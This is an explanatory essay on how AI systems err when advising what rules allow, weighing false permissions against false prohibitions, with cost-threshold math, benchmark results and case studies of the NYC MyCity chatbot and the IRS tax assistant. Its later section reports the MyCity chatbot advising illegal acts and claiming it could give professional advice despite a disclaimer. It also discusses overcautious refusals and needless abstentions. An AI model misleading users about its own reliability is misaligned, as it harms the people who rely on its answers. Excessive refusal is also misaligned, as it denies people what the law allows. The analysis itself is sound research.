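# Directional asymmetry of errors in AI regulatory guidance, and how to train and test for it

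## Two ways to be wrong about what a rule allows

People now ask AI systems what rules let them do, such as whether a tax deduction applies or a shipment needs a licence. "Regulatory guidance" here means the answers AI systems give to these questions, whether the rule is a statute or a hospital's internal policy, and not guidance on how to regulate AI. A system can err in two directions, by telling someone that a forbidden act is allowed or that an allowed act is forbidden. The two errors are rarely equally harmful, and a system may make one far more often than the other. "Directional asymmetry" refers to both of these differences. It affects what a system should answer when it is unsure and how developers should train and test it.

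Suppose a hospital research group asks an assistant, "May we share this dataset as de-identified?" De-identified data is, roughly, patient data with enough detail removed that privacy law no longer treats it as personal. This file still contains exact admission dates and small-town postcodes, and the rule forbids sharing it, but the assistant says yes. The group posts the file and other people download it. Nobody can retrieve those copies, and a stranger later uses the data to recognise a patient who had no part in the conversation.

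If the file is clean and the assistant answers no, the group may drop the release or spend weeks removing variables that another laboratory needed. The group may also ask the hospital's privacy office, which clears the file. This error can do harm too, since a study of a rare disease may never happen, but the group can usually still change its decision.

### Terms

A **false permission** is a statement that an action is allowed, or that a duty does not apply, when the rule forbids the action or imposes the duty. A **false prohibition** is a statement that an action is forbidden, or that a duty applies, when the rule allows the action or does not impose the duty. The definitions cover duties because "you need not file" lifts a constraint, just as "you may share" does.

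| | System answers "permitted" | System answers "prohibited" |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule permits the action** | Correct | False prohibition |
| **Rule prohibits the action** | False permission | Correct |

Each error has its own rate, calculated from one row of the table. The false-permission rate is the share of prohibited cases answered "permitted". The false-prohibition rate is the share of permitted cases answered "prohibited". Because the denominators differ, a test with thousands of questions provides little evidence about false permissions if only a handful of its cases are prohibited.

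A system can also **defer** instead of giving a verdict, by asking for missing facts, abstaining, or referring the person to a human. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) quotes a proposal by John Nay and Troy Paredes for government-run AI agents that businesses could ask for clearance in advance. Such an agent could approve a plan or raise concerns, but it could also defer by replying that it needs more information or that the case calls for human judgment. Deferral counts as neither error, though it delays the answer. A system that deferred on every question would be useless but have error rates of zero, so the two error rates mean little without the deferral rate.

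Research papers often call one of the two errors a "false positive", but they disagree about which one. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), Cofone and Strandburg take the viewpoint of the person a system judges, so a false positive is an undeserved favour, which corresponds to a false permission. Later in the paper, however, they use the term for wrongful flags by predictive policing software, which disadvantage the person flagged. O'Keefe and Frazier sketch a statute under which a tool decides whether a law covers a given AI model. A positive there is most naturally a finding that the law applies, so a false positive is a false prohibition. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a false positive means acting when the condition that would justify the act is false. That is a false permission if the act is releasing the data and a false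 prohibition if the act is blocking the release. Below, each error is named after the wrong answer given, whatever term the paper used.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Accuracy counts mistakes without regard to direction. Suppose a test has 100 questions about permitted acts and 100 about prohibited ones. One system makes 18 false permissions and 2 false prohibitions, and another has those numbers reversed. Both score 90%, but the first approves 18% of the prohibited acts and the second approves 2%. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) found that real models also differ in this way. Two models had the same 52% error rate on legal documents, but one tended to drop conditions and the other tended to invent them.

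*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), by Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, provides a starker case. It gave five models a rule and a set of facts and asked whether the facts complied. Compliant and non-compliant cases were roughly equal in number. Four general-purpose models scored between 90% and 92%. The fifth, a classifier built to screen chatbot conversations for unsafe content, scored 51.1% and answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time. On an evenly split test, this implies a false-permission rate of about 97% and a false-prohibition rate below 1%. The classifier therefore caught only about 3% of violations, while random guessing would have caught about half. Sadhu and colleagues had put regulatory text into a slot meant for the classifier's own safety categories, so the result is a warning about repurposed tools and only weak evidence about purpose-built ones.

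Models can also err more in the opposite direction on the same material. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), which introduced the collection of cases that Sadhu and colleagues used, reports that small general-purpose models did notably worse on permitted cases than on prohibited ones, while larger models did about equally well on both.

### What makes one error worse

Neither error is worse in general. Four features of the situation settle most cases.

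How serious an error is depends partly on whether the person can undo the act and on who bears the harm. If the harm falls on a third party, the person asking has less reason to double-check a convenient answer, and the third party has no chance to check it.

It also matters whether anyone will notice the error, because unnoticed errors go uncorrected and mislead the people who adjust the system. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an official whose overseers notice undeserved awards more readily than undeserved denials. A cautious official will then deny too often, whatever society would prefer. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that random errors should be roughly even, so a marked imbalance suggests that somebody chose it or failed to consider it. The choice may be a good one. Criminal law, for example, accepts, at least in its rhetoric, that it is better for ten guilty people to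 go free than for one innocent person to be punished.

The last feature is whether the person can get a second opinion. A human adviser is only a partial safeguard if the adviser has also seen the AI's answer. In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Some caseworkers answered questions about the rules unaided, and others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers controlled. On easy questions, which most caseworkers answered correctly without help, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because only four questions in the analysis were easy, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty. The caseworkers also could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, as the correlation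 between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04.

For the dataset, all four features make a wrong "yes" worse than a wrong "no". Nobody can retract the release, patients bear the harm, and re-identification may happen without the hospital noticing. A privacy office could have caught the error, but a group that has just been told it may release the data has no reason to consult one.

Similarly, if an assistant wrongly says that a study needs no ethics review, participants undergo procedures that no board examined, and later approval cannot change that. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists protocol deviations and audit findings among the possible results of wrong guidance from assistants built into clinical research software, so somebody may eventually notice the error. The opposite error usually just delays the study, because the researcher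 sends it to the board and the board says that it needs no review.

For export licences, it is less clear which error is worse. Goods that have left the country are hard to recover, and if they end up in a weapon, the harm falls on strangers. The exporter also faces penalties, so it has a reason to check, and it can ask the licensing authority before shipping. But a small firm that is wrongly told it needs a licence may turn the order down, and then no one learns that the answer was wrong.

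With benefits, a wrong "no" is often the worse error. Cofone and Strandburg judge that denying food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does society more harm than giving them to a family that does not. A wrong "no" from a chatbot can have the same effect as a denial by the agency, because people who are convinced by it never apply and no official sees their case. For *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, the benefits-software company Propel asked 44 models in August and September 2025 whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could be eligible for SNAP. GPT-3.5 answered that the savings "may make you ineligible". Most readers would take this hedged answer as a no, but savings do not matter for most applicants in 37 states and the District of Columbia. Newer models answered that it depends on the state and named the 13 states that still apply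 a limit, which amounts to asking where the person lives.

A wrong "yes" to the same question sends the person to an eligibility worker, who turns the application down. The person loses an afternoon or two but gets a second opinion, which the wrong "no" would have prevented.

Such losses are easy to overlook. *Missing Out 2025* (Ghelani, Godoy and Hession, 2025) estimates that £24.1 billion of benefits and discounted household tariffs will go unclaimed in Great Britain in 2025/26. Ghelani says in the BBC's *Seven million households missing out on benefits and support* that one cause is that people "just immediately assume they won't qualify". A chatbot that wrongly told them they didn't qualify would confirm that assumption, though the estimate doesn't measure AI error.

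Which error does more harm can also vary within a single programme. Gosciak and colleagues mention the question of whether a SNAP client must report a cash gift from a relative. The client must, and a chatbot that says otherwise gives a false permission, which may leave the client owing money back. A developer therefore cannot simply label all benefits advice "lean towards yes", because the more harmful error depends on the particular question.

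### Ranking cases and drawing the line

A verdict usually rests on a score, something like a probability that the act is lawful, even if the system doesn't show it. **Discrimination** is how well that score ranks lawful cases above unlawful ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lawful case scores higher than a randomly chosen unlawful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

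The system needs a cutoff to turn the number into a verdict, and it answers "permitted" when the number is above that cutoff. Raising the cutoff reduces false permissions and increases false prohibitions, but doesn't change discrimination. The resulting pair of error rates is the system's **operating point**. *OSReward* (2026) maps AI judges in this way, by how many failures and how many successes each one recognises when it checks another AI's work on a computer. Most of the judges tended to be lenient, and across all of them wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one. The best cutoff depends on how harmful each type of error is, and *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* gives a simple formula for choosing it.

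Better discrimination, by contrast, can lower both error rates at once. *CompliBench* (2026), a test of AI judges that check service dialogues against company guidelines, found that GPT-5's most common mistake was to apply the wrong guideline to a turn in the conversation. The same confusion made it penalise compliant behaviour in some places and miss violations in others, and changing the cutoff would not fix the problem.

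Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, shows how much models can differ in their balance of wrong answers and needless abstentions in legal work. The task is to pick which of several holdings (a court's rulings on a point of law) belongs to a cited case. Demir compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. On the standard test, the best of each kind tied at about 88%. Demir then removed the right holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 items and added the option "none of these". Jev, the most cautious decision model, still chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the altered items and needlessly answered "none" in 26.2% of the intact ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious ordinary model, chose wrongly in 37.8% of the altered items and abstained needlessly in fewer than 8% of the intact ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally,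 but many lawyers would prefer Jev's errors, because a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, whereas a needless abstention only requires one more search.

A system is **calibrated** if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the cases it gives a 90% chance of being lawful are lawful. A calibrated system can still be useless. If half the test cases are lawful, answering "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish lawful cases from unlawful ones. A system that gives every lawful case 60% and every unlawful case 55% ranks them perfectly, but its numbers mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities.

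When a system looks for prohibited acts, **recall** is the share of those acts that it flags, and **precision** is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions concern prohibited acts, and the system misjudges 10% of the prohibited acts and 10% of the lawful ones. It flags 45 of the 50 prohibited acts, a recall of 90%. It also flags 95 of the 950 lawful acts, so its precision is 45 out of 140, or 32%. About two-thirds of its warnings are wrong, and users who notice this may start to ignore the correct ones.

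### When compliance work is automated

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to take over many compliance tasks, such as tracking changes in the law, turning legal requirements into internal procedures and corresponding with regulators. They call this automated compliance. Sadhu and colleagues write that compliance systems built on language models are already in production, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes a similar move in US public benefits, where people wrongly denied by a state can go months without compensation. A widely used model that misreads a rule repeats the error to everyone who asks, while a human adviser's misreading misleads only that adviser's clients.

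O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that firms which properly use approved automated compliance tools might face fewer inspections, or receive a rebuttable presumption that they complied. They attach conditions, including that regulators be confident the tools work, but fewer inspections would still give regulators fewer chances to discover a false permission.

Their sample statute shows how easy it is to overlook the direction of an error. It would restrict the export of AI models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen, starting once an automated tool could identify such models with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each. The figures are placeholders that legislators could change. But a false positive burdens one developer with a restriction, while a false negative may let the means of making a pathogen leave the country. A legislature would probably not want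 the same limit on both.

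## How unequal costs set the bar for saying "permitted"

A developer who thinks one error is worse than the other needs a rule for answering that reflects this. The standard rule is to assign a cost to each error and give the answer with the lower expected cost, which is the probability that the answer is wrong multiplied by the cost of that error.

### The permission threshold

Let q be the probability that the action is lawful, C_P the cost of a false permission and C_R the cost of a false prohibition. "Permitted" is wrong only if the action is unlawful, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_P. "Prohibited" is wrong only if the action is lawful, so its expected cost is q × C_R. "Permitted" is the cheaper answer when

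(1 − q) × C_P < q × C_R, or equivalently q > C_P / (C_P + C_R).

The right-hand side is the **permission threshold**. If a false permission costs 20 times as much as a false prohibition, the threshold is 20/21, so the system should say "permitted" only when it assigns that answer a probability above about 95.2%. The threshold depends only on the **cost ratio**, C_P divided by C_R, so doubling both costs leaves it unchanged.

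| Cost ratio (false permission : false prohibition) | Permission threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 : 10 | 0.091 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 : 1 | 0.833 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.909 |
| 20 : 1 | 0.952 |
| 100 : 1 | 0.990 |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for any two-way decision. With this threshold, the best answer can go against the more likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, if a wrong "yes" is 20 times as bad as a wrong "no", an assistant that is 90% sure a dataset is clean should still answer no. If a wrong "no" about benefits is ten times as bad as a wrong "yes", the assistant should encourage anyone to apply who has more than a 9.1% chance of being eligible.

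Medicine has a matching rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) give the treatment threshold as harm / (harm + benefit), where harm is that of treating a patient without the disease and benefit is that of treating a patient with it. They trace this approach to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

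Here, the cost of an error is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the right answer. Suppose that releasing an unlawful dataset does 21 units of harm, while a correct "no" does 1 unit by making extra work for the research group. C_P is then 21 − 1 = 20, because the group would have had to do that work under the right answer. Elkan warns that it is easy to mistakenly measure different outcomes from different starting points, and recommends measuring them all from the situation before the decision.

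Costs can also differ from one question to the next. Elkan's bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs it $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. So the bank should approve a $100 payment if it is more than 84.5% likely to be legitimate, but a $2,000 payment only if it is more than 97.1% likely to be. A compliance assistant would likewise need a higher threshold for saying "permitted" when a question involves 50,000 patient records than when it involves 50.

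The rule works only if q is accurate. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested models that return a probability instead of text. For Jev, the cautious decision model in Demir's legal test, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was about 3 percentage points on one set of chatbot prompts and 29 points on a task of picking relevant scientific documents. A threshold of 0.952 has little meaning for a model with gaps of 29 points. If the model still ranks cases well, a developer can use labelled cases, as Elkan suggests, to find the score that corresponds to a true probability of 0.952. This works only for models that output a score. In Demir's test, users could set a threshold on the decision models' probabilities, but each ordinary language model offered only one operating point.

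### Adding the option to defer

Suppose that deferring costs an amount a, whether or not the action is lawful. Deferring is cheaper than permitting when a is less than (1 − q) × C_P, and cheaper than prohibiting when a is less than q × C_R. The rule then has three parts:

- answer "permitted" if q is above 1 − a/C_P;
- answer "prohibited" if q is below a/C_R;
- defer if q lies between the two.

With C_P = 20, C_R = 1 and a = 0.5, the system permits above 0.975, prohibits below 0.5 and defers in between.

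The idea goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which describes the best rule for declining to classify a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two equally costly errors. If each error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the system answers only when the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, so the band where it declines is symmetric around 0.5. When one error costs 20 times as much as the other, the band is no longer symmetric, and every case the system defers in the example above is at least as likely to be lawful as not.

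Pauker and Kassirer's paper also includes a middle band between two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the higher one, and orders a test in between. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is. For an AI system, the "test" is whatever follows the deferral, so *a* should include the chance that the human adviser gets the answer wrong.

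The deferral band disappears once deferring costs at least C_P × C_R / (C_P + C_R). If a false permission costs 20 and a false prohibition costs 1, that threshold is 0.952, so deferral is worth having as an option unless it costs nearly as much as a false prohibition. If both errors cost 1, the threshold is 0.5.

The cost of deferral depends on who is asking. A company with its own lawyers can forward the question and wait a day. Someone without a lawyer may have to pay for one, or take unpaid time off to visit an advice office. If deferral has a cost of 0.9 for that person, compared with 0.5 for the company, the system should answer the person "permitted" above a probability of 0.955 and "prohibited" below 0.9. It would then answer "prohibited" in most of the cases it would have deferred for the company.

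Some people give up when an assistant tells them to consult a lawyer. For them, a deferral has the same result as a "no", so the two-way threshold between "yes" and "no" applies again. In benefits advice, this makes the right answer more permissive. Suppose a wrong "no" carries a loss of 10, a wrong "yes" a loss of 1, and a referral a loss of 0.5 for someone who can easily reach an adviser. The system should refer that person if their chance of being eligible is between 5% and 50%. If the person would give up instead, the system should encourage them to apply at any chance above 9.1%. At a 30% chance, the person who can reach an adviser should get a referral, and the person who would give up should hear that applying is worthwhile.

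Asking the user a question usually takes much less time and money than referring them to a lawyer. Asking which state someone lives in takes seconds, so a system should try that before sending anyone elsewhere. Developers can also train a system to follow the three-way rule by setting the rewards for each kind of answer.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions, of which 700 concern lawful acts and 300 concern prohibited ones. System A makes 80 false permissions and 20 false prohibitions, while System B makes 20 false permissions and 80 false prohibitions. Both are 90% accurate. The table gives each system's weighted error total, with the less serious error given a weight of 1.

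| | 20 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,620 | 100 | 280 |
| System B | 480 | 100 | 820 |
| Always "prohibited" | 700 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Always "permitted" | 6,000 | 300 | 300 |

When a false "permitted" costs 20 times as much as a false "prohibited", system A costs more than twice as much as answering "prohibited" every time, even though that blanket answer is only 30% accurate. A does worse than the blanket "prohibited" at any cost ratio above 8.5, and B does so only above 31. When a false "prohibited" costs 10 times as much as a false "permitted", B is the system that does worse than a blanket answer. It costs 820, while answering "permitted" every time would cost 300. The net benefit score includes this comparison with blanket answers.

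The penalty for deferring can also change how the systems compare. At 0.5 per deferral, deferring on all 1,000 questions gives a total penalty of 500, which is lower than for system A or for answering no to every question, and barely higher than for system B. A developer who sets the deferral penalty too low can make a system that never answers look good.

### How base rates move the best operating point

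The **base rate** here is the share of questions that concern lawful acts. It affects how likely a given action is to be lawful and how many chances the system has to make each error, but not the permission threshold, which depends only on costs.

System A wrongly permits 26.7% of prohibited acts and wrongly prohibits 2.9% of lawful ones. For system B the figures are 6.7% and 11.4%. Suppose those rates and the 20 to 1 cost ratio stay the same, but 990 of the 1,000 questions now concern lawful acts. A's weighted errors total about 82 and B's about 126, so A is now the better system. B is better until about 98% of questions concern lawful acts. Beyond that, there are so few prohibited acts to catch that B's extra caution mostly produces wrong prohibitions.

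A system with an adjustable score can move to a better operating point instead. Liu and colleagues give the condition for the best point as a slope, which here equals the cost ratio multiplied by the number of prohibited cases per lawful case. With a cost ratio of 20 to 1 and 70% of questions lawful, the slope is about 8.6. Wrongly permitting one more percentage point of the prohibited acts is then worthwhile only if it lets the system correctly permit at least 8.6 more percentage points of the lawful ones. With 95% of questions lawful, the slope falls to about 1.1, and the system should permit much more freely.

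Probabilities also need correcting when a system moves from a test set to real use. Elkan proved a formula for this, equivalent to multiplying the odds that a case is lawful by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. Suppose a system trained on an evenly split set gives an action a 96% chance of being lawful, or odds of 24 to 1. If only 30% of real questions concern lawful acts, the odds drop to about 10 to 1 and the probability to 91%. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the right answer changes from "permitted" to "prohibited". The formula assumes that lawful and unlawful questions each look the way they did in the test set, which may not hold if, for example, people start rewording their questions after a refusal.

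### Capping one error instead of pricing both

Some costs are hard to put a number on. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of anxiety and pain after a wrong medical test result. **Neyman-Pearson classification** avoids the problem by capping one error rate and minimizing the other. A hospital might require a false-permission rate of at most 10% and, among the systems that meet that limit, choose the one that wrongly refuses the fewest lawful requests. System B would qualify, but system A would not.

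Tian and Feng (2021) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* that this approach needs no statement of costs. But they also solve capped problems by converting them into cost-sensitive ones, and a cap implies a relative cost for each type of error. Suppose that loosening the hospital's cap slightly would permit 3 more prohibited releases and 30 more lawful ones. A hospital that turns this down is treating one false permission as at least as bad as 10 false prohibitions. If it would reject that ratio when stated openly, the cap is too tight.

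Meeting a cap on the available data also doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) generated 1,000 artificial datasets and set the cutoff on each so that the error rate in that dataset was at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers stayed under 5% on the whole population. Huang found that classifiers tuned to a limit on their training data miss it on average on new data, because the tuning fits chance patterns.

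Tong and colleagues propose setting aside some prohibited cases and using them to choose a stricter cutoff. To be 95% confident that the false-permission rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 prohibited cases that were not used in training. If the system would wrongly permit more than 5% of prohibited acts, the chance that it gets all 59 right is below 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. With exactly 59 cases, the cutoff has to be high enough to reject every one. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, so a developer would have to repeat the process if the law changed.

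A cap on the false-permission rate doesn't depend on the base rate, which is useful when the data misrepresent how common prohibited acts are. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, classified posts about strikes on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censors had removed many of the reports of real strikes. Standard methods, which aim for overall accuracy, missed 67% to 100% of the real strike posts in the data, while versions with a 20% cap missed 15% to 20%. However, a fixed cap doesn't adjust when prohibited acts really do become rarer and the best operating point changes.

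Messoudi and Mansar instead cap the share of "allow" answers that are wrong. Unlike the false-permission rate, this share depends on the base rate. If 99% of questions concern lawful acts, a system that permits everything is wrong in only 1% of its permissions, but its false-permission rate is 100%. Messoudi and Mansar studied systems that must block or allow every case and cannot hand uncertain ones to a human. Simple ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the cap in about half of the settings where they could measure the result, while a method with a statistical safety margin exceeded it in 7.8%. When that method can't certify any threshold, the system blocks everything. This is reasonable for malicious prompts, but in benefits advice it would turn away every eligible person.

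### Who sets the ratio

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* includes decisions with a missing cost. In one, a college must decide whether to support a student who may drop out. Failing to help a student who then leaves costs 1,000, but the prompt omits the cost of unnecessary support. The threshold can't be calculated without that cost, so the correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

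An assistant that gives a verdict weighs the two possible errors, wrongly saying "permitted" and wrongly saying "prohibited", at some ratio, whether or not anyone chose it. Even reporting whichever reading of the law is more likely weighs them 1 to 1. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that there is "no universally correct utility function" for emergency medical advice. Staff in a crowded emergency department and an anxious parent can reasonably want different trade-offs.

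It matters most that the parties get right which error is worse, and they often don't need to agree on an exact ratio. If one wants 10 to 1 and another wants 40 to 1, they disagree only about cases with a probability between 0.909 and 0.976. But if one wants 10 to 1 and the other wants 1 to 10, they disagree about everything between 0.091 and 0.909.

In practice, the organisation that runs the system (the deployer) often sets the cost ratio. Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Decision*, a study of card fraud from U.S. Bank, have the institution specify the costs and raise them with the size of the payment. Liu and colleagues likewise want the trade-off in a clinical tool to match the institution's policy. This suits a bank whose own money is at risk. But Elkan measures costs against the state of "the agent" before it decides, which would leave out the patients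 when a hospital releases data. The deployer also has a reason to set the ratio too high, like the cautious official in Cofone and Strandburg's example, if people can sue over a wrong "yes" but never learn of a wrong "no".

Users have a good claim to choose the cost ratio when they bear the costs of both kinds of error. A taxpayer who would repay a wrongly claimed deduction with interest can decide how much risk to take. The claim is weak when strangers bear the harm. For example, a researcher who wants to publish a dataset has a strong incentive to choose a low ratio.

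The patients in that dataset have the most to lose from a false permission, but nobody can easily ask them, and they may not agree. Someone with a rare disease may want the study to go ahead more than they fear being identified. A regulator can weigh such interests and has the authority to do so. But it writes general rules, and which error is worse can change from one question to the next, even within a single benefits programme. Legislators may also overlook the direction of errors, as the equal 1% limits in O'Keefe and Frazier's sample statute suggest.

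The most defensible arrangement assigns the choice of cost ratio according to who bears the harm. Regulators would set a minimum ratio where a wrong "yes" injures people outside the conversation, and a maximum where a wrong "no" denies people something the law gives them. Users would choose the ratio where the consequences are their own. Deployers would set it in the remaining cases and publish the ratio they use so that others can challenge it.

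### Many small refusals against a few serious permissions

One objection to high ratios is that false prohibitions may do more total harm because there are so many of them. The example with 990 lawful questions supports this. System B makes about 113 false prohibitions and, on average, less than one false permission. Even at a ratio of 20 to 1, the false prohibitions account for about 90% of its cost.

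The threshold already accounts for how many questions concern lawful acts, because choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss on each question also minimizes the expected total. When nearly all questions concern lawful acts, a calibrated system assigns most of those acts a high probability of being lawful, so it permits more of them at the same threshold. The objection does hold against a tight cap and against saying no whenever there is any doubt. It also holds if somebody has set C_R too low, which is easy to do because few people report a study they abandoned or a benefit they never claimed.

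The reply depends on costs simply adding up, and sometimes they don't. A researcher who gets one wrong refusal may check with the privacy office, but after ten they may stop asking and release data without advice, so the later refusals do more harm than the first. False permissions can compound as well, if one misreading leads many hospitals to publish the same kind of file and a stranger can then combine the files.

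Some people would refuse to add the two harms together, because they think no number of delayed studies can justify exposing one patient. A cap on false permissions fits that view better than a weight that trades them off against delays. They would still have to accept a cap above zero, because only a system that never says "permitted" is guaranteed to give no false permissions.

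## What happened to people given wrong official guidance

The examples so far used invented harms. Records of wrong government advice show what harm real errors caused and who suffered it. They cannot show how often each kind of error happens, because journalists, scholars and litigants picked the cases, and nobody counted the correct answers.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI services, to help business owners follow city rules. The city promised that the chatbot, part of its MyCity portal, would give "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, a March 2024 news investigation, found that it often advised owners to do illegal things. According to its answers, they could take workers' tips, refuse cash and turn away tenants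 who pay rent with housing vouchers. But the city requires businesses to accept cash, and landlords may not reject tenants over their source of income, except in some small buildings where the landlord's family lives.

The Associated Press ran its own test a few days later. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the chatbot was still giving illegal advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* added questions from readers. The table sorts the main errors in the three articles by direction.

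| Topic | Wrong answer | Error | Who suffers if someone acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Employers may take tips, and may fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment or not disclosing a pregnancy | False permission | Workers |
| Housing | Landlords may refuse vouchers, lock tenants out and charge any rent | False permission | Tenants |
| Trade | Businesses may refuse cash, conceal funeral prices and serve cheese that a rat has bitten | False permission | Customers |
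| Waste | Businesses need not compost | False permission | The public |
| Repairs | Tenants may not withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs | Apparently a false prohibition | Tenants |

Nearly all of these are false permissions, and they would usually harm someone other than the person asking. But the imbalance doesn't show that the chatbot leaned towards yes, because a question can expose a false permission only if the right answer is "prohibited". Reporters looking for illegal advice had good reason to ask about things the law forbids. A tenants' lawyer asked the question about repairs, which the law sometimes allows, and the chatbot's error there was a false prohibition. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, which could be true whatever its rates of false permissions and false prohibitions were.

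The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. It correctly told one reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but gave ten colleagues the wrong answer.

The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the chatbot's advice. At least one business owner noticed errors and alerted a trade association. If a landlord believed the chatbot and turned a tenant away, the tenant would probably never learn why.

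Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. The city added a warning not to use the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at about half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the press coverage and suggested the closure to save money. The chatbot was offline by 4 February, almost two years after the first report.

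### The tax agency's rule-based assistant

Even a tool that doesn't use a language model can give wrong answers. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has offered an Interactive Tax Assistant since 2010. The user picks a topic and answers a fixed series of questions, and the tool displays an answer that the agency wrote and checked in advance. The tool receives more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year.

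Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied the tax assistant in *Automated Agencies*, a review of automated guidance across the US government. The officials they interviewed trusted their agencies' tools, and one said none of the content "could ever be inaccurate". Blank and Osofsky found that the assistant was often right on simple matters such as filing deadlines, but that its answers to slightly harder questions departed from the law, sometimes in the taxpayer's favor and sometimes against.

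*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses three examples from their later book. In one, a recent graduate with a job at a large company asks whether the cost of an MBA is tax-deductible. The tool answers that it is, then adds further down that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses. This means the graduate can't deduct the cost, but a reader who stops at the first line would believe it is deductible.

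In the other two examples, the tool's answer is too unfavourable to the user. A student whose swimming scholarship requires her to stay eligible for competitions is asked how much of it was payment for services she had to perform. She selects "All" and is told that the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the university would not cancel it when the student cannot take part, and the tool has no question about that. In the last example, a user is told that the cost of a home health aide is not deductible, although the user's unusual circumstances arguably justify a deduction. The three users are invented, but the tool's answers are real.

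Blank and Osofsky use the word **simplexity** for this practice of presenting complex or ambiguous law as if it were clear and simple. Some exceptions forbid what the general rule allows and others allow what it forbids, so simplexity produces errors in both directions and doesn't make an answer more cautious. For example, artificial teeth are generally a deductible medical expense, but not for an aspiring model who wants them only for appearance. Leaving out that exception creates a false permission, while leaving out the exception for athletic scholarships creates a false prohibition.

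A single sentence can mislead different people in opposite directions. Emma, the US immigration agency's chatbot, told permanent residents that travel of less than a year usually doesn't affect their status. Someone planning eight months abroad may take this as permission and not learn that an absence that long can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. Someone who has already been away for more than a year may conclude that she can't come back, although border officers have discretion to readmit her.

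Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS chose answers that are right for most taxpayers and accepted that some would get wrong ones. Under that policy, telling every taxpayer that home health aides are not deductible can be highly accurate overall but wrong for everyone who could claim the deduction.

Asking more questions would identify some of those people, but Cauble points out that answering the questions can itself require legal knowledge, even when they are worded in everyday language. Whether a scholarship is "payment for services" sounds like a question of fact, but the student has no way of knowing that courts and rulings have given the phrase a technical meaning.

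People also misread guidance that is more complete. In *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, Cauble (2026) showed 2,191 US adults a tax question and either an IRS publication, screens from the Interactive Tax Assistant or an invented helpline conversation. Depending on the group, 29% to 95% reached a conclusion that conflicted, or might conflict, with the law. Among people who were wrong or possibly wrong, 53% to 75% felt very or extremely confident, about the same as among those who were probably right (53% to 76%).

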